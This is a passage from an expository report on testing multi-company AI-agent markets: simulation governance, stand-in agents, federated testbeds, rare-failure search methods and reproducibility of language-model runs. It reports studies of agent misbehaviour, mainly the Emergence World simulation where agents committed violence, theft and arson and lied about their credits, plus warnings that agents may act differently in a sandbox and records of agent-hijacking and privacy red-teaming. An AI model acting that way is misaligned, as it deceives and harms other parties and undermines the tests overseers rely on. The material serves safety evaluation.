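Meta can run thousands of bots on its own platform because it owns both the software and the bots. In a market where many companies' agents trade with one another, no company owns both. A retailer can copy its own purchasing agent into a simulation, but it has no access to the prompts, tools and memories of its suppliers' agents and doesn't know which versions the suppliers will release next month. The suppliers know just as little about the retailer's agent. In their 2026 guidance, Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap.

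### What a tester can see and control

The size of the gap depends on who sets the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Its testers can load the real agents, read every log, reword any prompt and restart a run from any point.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, such as those of an online marketplace. A tester knows the message formats and what each action commits a company to, so the simulated environment can be accurate. But the tester can observe only how other companies' agents behave, not their internal workings. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared agreement could require every member to take part in joint tests.

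In an open environment, no central authority sets rules, and a company's agent may deal with anyone who contacts it. The tester doesn't know how many other agents there are or who owns them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A simulation with 1.5 million independent stand-ins would probably underestimate how often the real agents act together. The tester can still simulate a hostile counterparty to see what damage it could do, but has little basis for estimating how often such damage would occur.

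The tier depends on where a company deploys its agent, not on how capable the agent is. The same purchasing agent could order from another department, trade on a marketplace and buy from strangers on the open web. Passing a test with the company's own agents is weak evidence of how it will do in the other two settings.

### Building stand-ins for other companies' agents

The cheapest solution is for the tester to build substitutes for the missing agents. Many companies' agents run on a few commercial models that anyone can pay to use, so the tester can use the same models and write the instructions a competitor might have given. This requires nobody's permission and reveals no secrets. Competitors also can't distort the test by submitting an unusually well-behaved agent, because they don't take part.

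Tests that guess at the instructions given to another company's agent may still be useful, since in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made less difference than the choice of model. But a guess can easily miss a tool or spending limit that matters in a crisis. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing against a range of plausible counterparties, but warn that the results depend heavily on the tester's assumptions about them.

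If a competitor's agent is already active, the tester can fit a stand-in to its observed behaviour. Suppose a rival seller matched 180 of the tester's last 200 price cuts, none of them larger than 5 per cent. A stand-in that matches each cut with a probability of 0.9 reproduces this record well. But the tester can't tell from this record what the rival would do if prices fell by 40 per cent. It might keep matching the cuts, or it might have a minimum price that it hasn't reached yet. The tester can simulate both versions, and if the market fails in both, it doesn't matter much which is right.

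Unlike guessing, fitting needs a long record of the rival's actions, which doesn't exist yet for many markets. Reid and colleagues describe how agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

### Emergence World

Many developers will be tempted to fill a simulated market with copies of their own agent. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied what can change when agents share a world with other models. They built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and ran five versions of it for 15 days each. Every version had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four versions each ran all ten agents on a different model, and the fifth mixed the four models. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the tools made them possible.

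| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world | Agents in mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived. If each agent had fared as its model did alone, the two Claude agents and three Gemini agents would have survived. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it, and that testing a model in isolation is therefore incomplete.

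The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found similar broad outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each, so every comparison in the table is between one mixed world and one single-model world. The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed ten violations, nine of them by the same agent. Claude's increase came from three violations, all by one agent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 0.6, 3.1 and 7.8 per cent, so they differed from one another far more than the two Gemini averages did.

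The choice of measure also matters. The Claude world had no violence, theft or arson, but it had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. Typically, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that it had some. In the mixed world, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent, though that world had only two Claude agents.

Emergence World used agents running on different models, but the same researchers wrote the instructions for every agent, so the simulation did not represent agents from different companies. Real companies' agents would also differ in their tools, goals and spending limits.

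### Bringing the real agents together

Companies could instead contribute their own agents. One way is for each company to give a neutral host a sealed copy of its agent, which the host runs without looking inside. The host can keep each agent's version fixed and start thousands of runs from the same state. The host does most of the work, because it has to run many companies' software safely and provide dummy versions of the databases the agents normally use. The companies have to trust both the host and the seal. If an agent calls a model on another company's servers, the host has to leave that connection open, which makes the sandbox harder to isolate.

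The alternative is a federated simulation, in which each company runs its agent on its own computers and connects it through a common interface. The established precedent is the High Level Architecture, which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1990s to link separate military simulators. It later became the IEEE 1516 standard. The participants agree on which data to exchange, and a central program passes messages between them and coordinates their clocks.

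The clocks need coordination because one simulator may compute much faster than another. Each participant declares a lookahead, the shortest simulated delay before any new message it sends can take effect. The others can then safely advance to the time

T = min(tᵢ + Lᵢ)

where tᵢ is the current simulated time of participant i and Lᵢ is its lookahead. Suppose a seller is at 100 seconds with a lookahead of 2, and a courier is at 101 seconds with a lookahead of 5. A buyer can advance to 102 seconds, because no message with an earlier time can still arrive. If the seller's computer then needs a minute to produce a reply, the buyer waits, and the delay doesn't change the simulated market. But the companies do have to state honestly how quickly their agents would respond in the real one.

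A federated simulation protects secrets well, because an agent's prompts and memories never leave its company. Rivals can still learn from the agent's behaviour, for example by making thousands of test offers to find the lowest price it accepts, so the host should limit the number of offers. The companies share the computing costs, but getting them all online at once is difficult. If 20 companies are each online 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all 20 are online together only 36 per cent of the time.

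Using real agents also creates an incentive to cheat. A company may submit a cautious version for the test and deploy a more aggressive one in the market. This is easiest in a federated simulation, where only the company can see what it has connected. With a sealed copy, the host can at least give it situations from the real market's records and compare its choices with the live agent's. If the live agent undercut its rivals in 30 of 100 situations and the copy does so in only five, the company should have to explain the difference. Even if a company submits its agent honestly, the agent may behave differently in a sandbox, as Reid and colleagues warn.

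### The Bank of England's exercise

Financial regulators have run a joint test of this kind, with companies' staff instead of agents. In 2023 the Bank of England (2024) launched its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms responded to the same imaginary crisis. Central banks had mostly studied such crises with models alone, which did not capture well how firms behave under stress. Conventional stress tests involved firms but usually covered one sector at a time.

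The crisis lasted ten business days. Yields on UK government bonds, called gilts, rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaulted. Each firm worked out how these events would affect it and reported what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, estimated the effect on whole markets, and compared what each firm expected others to do with what those others planned.

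In the second round, the Bank discussed the combined results with the firms. It then made the shock to corporate bonds larger and borrowing conditions worse, to reflect how the firms' own actions would have affected the markets. It asked the firms how their plans would change.

The exercise showed that firms and their banks had conflicting plans, which a firm could not have discovered by testing its own plan alone. Firms other than banks had to find about £94 billion to cover losses and risks on their trading positions. Many expected to borrow more against their gilts, but the banks were generally unwilling to lend more and in some cases might not have renewed existing loans. Pension schemes and others would also have sold corporate bonds faster than buyers would take them, which could have brought that market close to a standstill. The gilt market kept working, but banks would soon have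 become unwilling to buy if more gilts had been sold.

The Bank stresses that the exercise was not a forecast. The results depend on what firms said they would do and on their positions on 31 October 2023. On that date hedge funds were lending more cash against gilts than they borrowed, but during 2024 they became large borrowers. Most participants were large firms, so the Bank had to estimate how smaller ones would react.

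Two rounds are enough to find a mismatch but not to follow a spiral of sales and falling prices over many steps. In a similar exercise, software agents could act in the simulated market for thousands of rounds, instead of only describing their plans. The Bank also made clear that it was not testing the resilience of individual firms, which probably made firms more willing to answer candidly. The host of a shared agent test could make the same promise.

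### Who could host a shared test

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public example of a shared simulation containing the agents that competing companies deploy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as a bottleneck for research on agents with different owners, and invites proposals to build them.

ARIA, a UK government research agency, has the most concrete plan. Its nearly £50 million programme, *Scaling Trust*, includes an arena where agents will run small organisations, trade and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA set aside about £10 million for the arena and planned to launch it in October 2026, but the agency now expects it to open in early 2027.

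The proposal resembles a federated simulation, since teams connect their agents through interfaces and ARIA doesn't intend to host them. It would score each agent on how well it completes tasks and respects its security rules. These scores are useful, but they don't measure losses to the whole economy. Prizes worth millions of pounds will also attract agents built to win, which may differ from those that companies deploy.

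The Bank of England is well placed to host a test for finance because it already has experience with confidential plans from competing firms. It is working with international counterparts on simulations of herding by AI trading agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). A marketplace operator could host a test for its sellers and make participation a condition of entry, though sellers may be reluctant to trust an operator that also competes with them.

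Government AI institutes could work with a specialist company. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. NIST's AI centre, its UK counterpart and several AI laboratories then analysed the results together. This shows that rival laboratories can cooperate on data from an outside host, although the competition tested attacks on agents, not failures of a whole market.

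Competition law is a serious obstacle because it restricts the exchange of sensitive information between rivals, and a log of how each seller would set its prices is very sensitive. The host could keep the logs confidential, give each company only its own agent's records and publish combined results. It should also erase the agents' memories after each run, because pricing agents that learned to keep prices high in the simulation could do the same in the real market.

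Companies may also refuse because a test could expose their agents' weaknesses. ARIA plans to make all results public eventually, including transcripts, which helps researchers but could show attackers which tricks work. A host could instead tell an agent's owner about a weakness first and publish after it is fixed, as security researchers often do with software flaws. But some weaknesses have no quick fix, and a company that learns of one may find it harder to defend itself in court if it deploys the agent anyway.

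Even a well-run test may miss the riskiest agents, because their companies have the most reason not to take part. The host can represent these agents with stand-ins and vary how aggressively the stand-ins behave. A regulator or marketplace that can require participation should do so before companies come to depend on their agents, while it can still credibly threaten to refuse an agent entry.

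## Searching for rare failures

A tester who only repeats the simulation will probably never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, even if the simulation includes every company's real agent. If each run represents one trading session, that failure would happen about ten times a day in a marketplace with a million daily sessions. Engineers who test aircraft systems and automated cars face the same problem and have methods that find rare failures in far fewer runs. Some of these methods also estimate how often the failures occur.

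### Why repetition is too slow

Repeating the run and counting the failures is called Monte Carlo simulation. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the typical error of the resulting estimate after n runs, relative to the true failure probability p:

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

Rarer failures take more runs to estimate with the same accuracy. If n runs produce no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that p, the chance of failure in each run, is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

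| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% error | Clean runs needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |

At the illustrative $1,500 per run used earlier, the last row would cost $15 billion for the estimate and $450 million for the clean runs. For common failures, plain repetition is still a good choice. As Beck and Zuev point out, its accuracy doesn't depend on how many random inputs the model has or how complicated the failure conditions are.

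### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose each of the 40 agents in the polling example wakes with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The server overloads only if at least 34 are awake, which happens about once in 240,000 runs. We can calculate this probability exactly, so the example is a convenient test of the method. Estimating it by plain repetition would take 24 million runs for a 10 per cent error.

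The tester instead wakes each agent with a probability of 0.85, and the server now overloads in 61 per cent of runs. Each overload counts not as one failure but as a small fraction of one, called its weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here x stands for all the random draws in a run, p(x) is their probability under real conditions, and q(x) is their probability under the riskier conditions. For a run with 34 agents awake, the weight is (0.5/0.85)³⁴ × (0.5/0.15)⁶, or about 0.00002. The sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs, estimates the real failure probability. About 310 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error.

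The method can also produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose that in one run out of 10,000, a news item wakes all 40 agents at once. This raises the true failure probability about 25-fold. But when the agents wake independently with probability 0.85, all 40 are awake in only one run out of 670, so a tester who does 310 runs has a 63 per cent chance of never seeing it. The estimate is then 25 times too low, and nothing in the results reveals the error. If such a run occurs, its weight is so large that the estimate is at least double the true value. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) attributes the very poor results of some standard ways of choosing q to outcomes like this one, which are rare under q but have a very large weight.

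### Learning the riskier distribution

It was easy to guess that 0.85 would work, but a realistic simulation has thousands of random inputs. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable q through trial runs.

The tester starts with 1,000 runs under real conditions. Probably none of them overloads the server, so the tester takes the 2 per cent that came closest, in which about 69 per cent of the agents are awake on average. The next 1,000 runs wake each agent with a probability of 0.69, and about 17 of them overload. From these failed runs, the tester calculates a new waking probability:

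new probability = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of agents awake in failed run i and wᵢ is its weight. The result is about 0.855, close to the guess. Including the final 310 runs, the whole procedure takes about 2,300 runs instead of 24 million. But it can learn only from what happens in the trial runs. The first 1,000 have a 90 per cent chance of not including the news item, and after that the search concentrates on agents that wake independently.

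### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities as they are and puts the effort into runs that are already close to failure. The tester chooses a series of events that a run has to pass through on its way to failure, each less likely than the one before. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) writes the failure probability as a product:

p = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × … × P(B₅ | B₄)

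Take a bank like the one Fu and colleagues simulated, which survives eight withdrawals but not nine, and suppose its depositors rarely leave. The five events could be one, three, five, seven and nine withdrawals. The tester does 1,000 runs, of which perhaps 100 reach the first withdrawal, and saves the full state of each at that moment. The next 1,000 runs start from these saved states with fresh random numbers, and so on. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, p is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The relative error is

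√[5 × (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1)] = 21 per cent

after 5,000 runs, most of them shortened. Plain repetition would need about 2.2 million full runs to do as well. The 21 per cent assumes that the runs at each level are independent, however, and runs that start from the same saved state share a past. The real error is therefore usually larger.

*Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) applies splitting to power stations and says a main advantage is that nobody has to find a riskier distribution. This also helps with language-model agents, because the tester doesn't need to know the probability of any reply. But splitting works only if chance still affects a run after it starts. In the polling example, the only random draw decides who wakes, so a copy of a half-finished run would end exactly like the original.

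The tester also needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good one as notoriously hard. Counting withdrawals, for example, can be misleading because the count is still zero when a rumour has reached every depositor but nobody has acted on it yet.

### Adaptive stress testing

An engineer who wants to fix a system may care less about the exact failure probability than about seeing a failure that could plausibly happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. At the end of the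 run, its total reward is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ended in failure, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it did not

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance x in state s at step t, R is a bonus for reaching a failure, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. The miss distance helps the program improve before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failures the program gets the highest score for the most likely one. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each together score −6.9, which is higher than the −8.5 for a pair with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02.

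The program can learn by reinforcement learning or, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. At each point in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / m)

where Q is the average reward of earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the point, m is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches the program has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling on the first decent result. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages.

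Many simulators don't let an outside program see or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues get around this by using a search program that chooses only the seeds of the random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier point by replaying them.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100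 encounters.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower up towards the other. One three-aircraft case was a small-scale systemic failure. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare circumstances, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system instructed them all to fly at the same climb rate. They followed the instruction and continued to converge. The developers already knew of this problem, which testing pairs of aircraft could not have revealed.

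The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found ten in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. This kind of comparison would suit a company about to replace one version of an agent with another, because it looks directly for what the update made worse.

### A likely failure is not a probability

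The 18 per cent is the success rate of the search, not an estimate of how often aircraft nearly collide. In a separate test of a later prototype, near-collisions occurred in about 0.017 per cent of nearly six million simulated encounters.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. The most likely failure can account for only a small part of that total. Suppose it has a probability of 0.001, and 10,000 other failures each have a probability of one in a million. The total is 0.011, so fixing the most likely failure removes only 9 per cent of the risk.

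The failure that a search reports as most likely is the most likely under its model of the disturbances, which can be wrong. In some of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Lee and colleagues thought this was even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Someone who knows the real system should therefore review the failures a search finds before anyone redesigns the system to prevent them.

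### Accelerated driving tests

A search can estimate how likely a failure is if it tracks the weights that correct for oversampling rare events. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for automated cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used recorded traffic to work out how likely each manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles was, then trained those vehicles to behave dangerously at selected moments. The vehicles drove normally the rest of the time.

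Most moments on the road are safe, so a learning program learns nothing about crashes from them. In one set of tests, the researchers removed 99.78 per cent of time steps from the training data and kept only those in which a crash could soon happen. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32 per cent of tests, about 20,000 times the rate in normal traffic. After weighting to correct for this difference, the estimate matched the normal rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests. Estimating that rate with a 30 per cent error margin would have required 190 million tests of 400 metres each in normal traffic, compared with about 91,000 in the trained traffic.

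The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. But one version of the training procedure underestimated the crash rate, an error that is easy to miss. Feng and colleagues detected it because they had also run 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic. Running that many tests with language-model agents would be too expensive, but a tester could first try the method on a small version of the system, where running enough ordinary tests is affordable.

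The estimate also covers only what the researchers varied, mainly traffic and the shape of the road. Weather, for example, was not included.

### When the disturbance is a message

In the driving tests, a vehicle could choose from 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second, each with a probability derived from traffic data. In an ecosystem of language-model agents, the disturbance may be a message such as "our warehouse has flooded and we can't deliver this week". There is no fixed list of such messages and no obvious way to estimate how likely each one is.

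The probability that a language model assigns to a message is a poor measure of how plausible the message is, because it is the probability of one exact wording under one particular prompt. A model writes one token at a time, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole message. If each of 60 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the message has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A search that used this probability in its reward would favour short messages over plausible ones. It would also score a flood in a flood-prone region the same as a flood in a desert if the prompt didn't mention the location.

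A better approach is to group messages by meaning and estimate how often each kind occurs. If 40 of the last 20,000 messages from suppliers announced a missed delivery, the estimated probability of that disturbance is 0.002 per message. A set of these estimates is called a usage model. For a market that hasn't opened yet, the tester has to assume the rates, and any failure probability then depends on those assumptions. Without a usage model, the probability of a failure in real use is undefined, because the tester hasn't specified what the simulated runs are a sample of.

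Published tests of multi-agent systems often don't answer this question. *MA-Mesh* (2026) injects crashed agents, altered prompts and corrupted messages. It chooses each type of prompt alteration with equal probability and affects at least one agent in every run. This is a sensible way to compare how well designs cope with faults, but the resulting failure rates don't apply to ordinary operation.

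A hostile participant chooses its messages to do harm, so the frequency of those messages in normal use is a poor measure of the danger. The tester can instead limit the attacker's resources, for example to 20 messages and $100, and search for the worst result within those limits.

### Scoring how close an ecosystem is to collapse

The search also needs an equivalent of miss distance. Corso and colleagues describe a general measure called robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a requirement. For the server, robustness is the lowest value of capacity minus load during the run, and a value below zero is a failure. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, a run that peaks at 960 has a robustness of 40, and one that peaks at 1,020 has a robustness of −20. For the bank, robustness could be the number of further withdrawals it can survive.

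When there are several requirements, the tester should put their margins on a common scale. Otherwise, if one margin is in dollars and another in requests, the one with the larger numbers can dominate the search. The score should also include early signs of failure. In a market, the price may not move until the collapse has begun, so the score might include how many sellers have the same price or how many agents are close to triggering a rule that makes them sell.

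### What searches with language models have found

The estimation methods are so far most advanced for single models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They created the riskier distribution by changing the model's internal activity to make it less safe, and used the cross-entropy method to choose the size of the change. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unmodified model would require, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

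They also showed that a single test can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered with its most probable wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason to have a usage model.

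Other researchers have adapted splitting to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly moves the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting to estimate output probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also reports that for the rarest outputs, an older importance sampling method often finds no input that triggers them and so estimates a probability of zero.

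Importance sampling is much harder to apply to a whole ecosystem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its replies. If each of 1,000 replies has a weight of 0.99, the run has a weight of about 0.00004. Small differences between replies can therefore make the weights of whole runs vary enormously. Based on the driving tests, one possible solution is to change only the few replies that matter most.

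Searches that only look for failures have already worked on systems with several agents. *FLARE* (Hui, Li et al., 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that keeps changing a program's inputs to trigger new behaviour. It found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems in 16 open-source applications. In one application that makes short videos, the agents got stuck in a loop because the settings barred any agent from speaking twice in a row, which kept the agent responsible for ending the work from doing so. The applications are small teams of agents with one owner, and a count of failures doesn't show how often users would encounter them.

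*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) searched for ways in which one agent can talk another into revealing private information. The attacks it found also worked on other models and in other situations, so they were probably not specific to one set-up. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) trained an opponent only to make money from the agent under test, without giving it a list of attacks. They then turned the successful attacks into short rules for the agent's prompt, and these rules stopped most of the attacks. They did not need a usage model, because an opponent trained to make money will use whatever attacks work. As with the scammer bots in WW, the tester should retrain the opponent once the new rules are in the prompt.

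Published work on market-wide failures is less advanced. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) tests a language-model trading system against fixed, scripted attackers and proposes a learning attacker as the next step. Nagaraj and Lee could simulate 500,000 episodes of an agent fleet because they used a few equations in place of the agents. Even with that many runs, an estimate of a 1 in 100,000 failure probability would have a 45 per cent error. None of this work estimates the probability of a rare, market-wide failure with full language-model agents.

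### Searching with cheap surrogates first

A surrogate is a model that imitates another model but costs less to run. The tester can search for failures with surrogates, then repeat the most dangerous runs with the language-model agents. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reverses this order. It uses language-model agents to discover scenarios, then simple surrogates, which cost a thousandth as much, for the large-scale runs.

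*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate for the whole simulation instead of for each agent. The surrogate predicts which conditions lead to failure, and the researchers refine it as new results come in. This method suits systems with a few important inputs, such as the number of agents and the size of a shock, better than systems where the exact content of messages matters.

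A surrogate for an agent can predict individual decisions well and still mispredict how the group behaves. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), a surrogate worked when the other agents were spread symmetrically, but in states that arose from the group's own behaviour, it predicted that agents would stay put when agents run by the real language model moved. The researchers corrected the surrogate and tested it against 44 new runs with the real model. This kind of error is worrying in a search for collapses, because they are unusual group states for which a surrogate has little training data. Surrogates also generally need retraining for a new model or prompt format, according to *APS* (2026), which trained one on 8 million language-model decisions and used it to simulate 10 million agents.

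Suppose a surrogate flags 0.1 per cent of conditions as dangerous, and 40 of 50 full runs with the real agents under those conditions fail. The flagged conditions then contribute about 0.08 per cent to the failure probability. The tester also does 100 full runs under the remaining conditions and sees no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3 per cent, so the total could be between about 0.08 and 3 per cent. The surrogate greatly reduces the number of full runs needed to find failures, but ruling out the ones it misses takes as many as before.

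## Repeating the runs and testing their sensitivity

When a search finds a failure, the company whose agents caused it will want to see it again, perhaps by replaying the run step by step from its record. Another team may want to rebuild the simulation from its description to check that it behaves the same way. A sceptic may ask whether the conclusion still holds after reasonable changes, such as rewording the prompts. A simulation can meet one of these demands and fail the others, and language models make all three harder to meet.

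### Playing back one run

If all agents follow fixed rules, the seed of the random number generator is usually enough to reproduce a run. A language model's replies also vary by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same reply.

Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The answers differ because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes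 the order in which the processor adds numbers. The processor rounds as it adds, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. In a simulation, the changed reply then enters other agents' prompts, and the runs diverge further.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer matters, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the change raised processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. The method only helps testers who control the server, and answers can still vary with the hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran small open models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points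 across the 12 setups, which more precise arithmetic reduced to zero.

Replaying the logged replies avoids the problem with any model, even one the provider has retired. But logged replies can't show what would have happened if something in the run had been different. If the tester delays one message, the next agent receives a prompt with no logged reply, and the simulation has to call the model again.

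### When the model changes

That new call may reach a different model. Many providers offer both dated snapshots, which should stay fixed, and aliases, which are general names they can point at newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model. A tester should therefore use a snapshot and record its full name. Even then, none of the nine providers examined in the paper published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

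Identical runs on a pinned model can give different results about a month apart. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and eight identical ones in June. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, although, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), OpenAI promises that its pinned models are stable. Eight exact zeros might also mean that the format of the replies had changed and the analysis program could no longer read them.

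Checking for such changes can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service this way costs 14 cents a year. They found nine likely changes among 14 services from the company Fireworks, and seven among 36 from Nebius. The check can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only on services that reveal token probabilities, and only 23 per cent of those they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did. Testers can also protect a comparison between designs by alternating runs of each. If they run all of design A in May and all of design B in June, an update in between will look like a difference between the designs.

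### Describing the model so that others can rebuild it

A team that wants to rebuild a simulation needs a complete description of it. The usual standard for describing agent-based models is the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol, which ecologists introduced in 2006 and updated in 2010 and 2020. *VISA* (2026) explains that the overview covers the model's purpose, its variables and scales, and the order of events. The details cover the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels, which are the rules for how each part behaves.

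A language-model agent has no such rule to write down. Its behaviour depends on how the program assembles the prompt and turns the reply into an action. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) extend the protocol to cover this in *ODD+LLM*. They ask for the exact prompt text, the amount of history included, the method of extracting an action from the reply, and what happens when the program can't read the reply. They looked for such details in 28 published simulations and found 77 per cent of them missing or incomplete. One person did the scoring, so the figure is approximate, but none of the 28 papers fully specified its main call to the model.

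Downes and colleagues also showed how much one detail of a prompt can matter. They rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as their partner. The original prompt asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player will do. With that prompt, 7 of 20 runs of the rebuilt game settled on the letter that agents tended to prefer on their own. When the prompt addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter, and the agents agreed three times as fast. The original paper mentions the observer, but this detail is easy to miss. The rebuilt game used a different language model, so the experiment shows that the rebuilt version is sensitive to this detail, not that the original result was wrong.

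### How many runs are enough

Thirty runs with 40 agents each produce 1,200 final decisions, but not 1,200 independent observations. Agents in the same run read one another's messages and see the same prices, so one early accident can push them all in the same direction. If m agents' decisions within a run have a correlation of ρ, then R runs are worth

R × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

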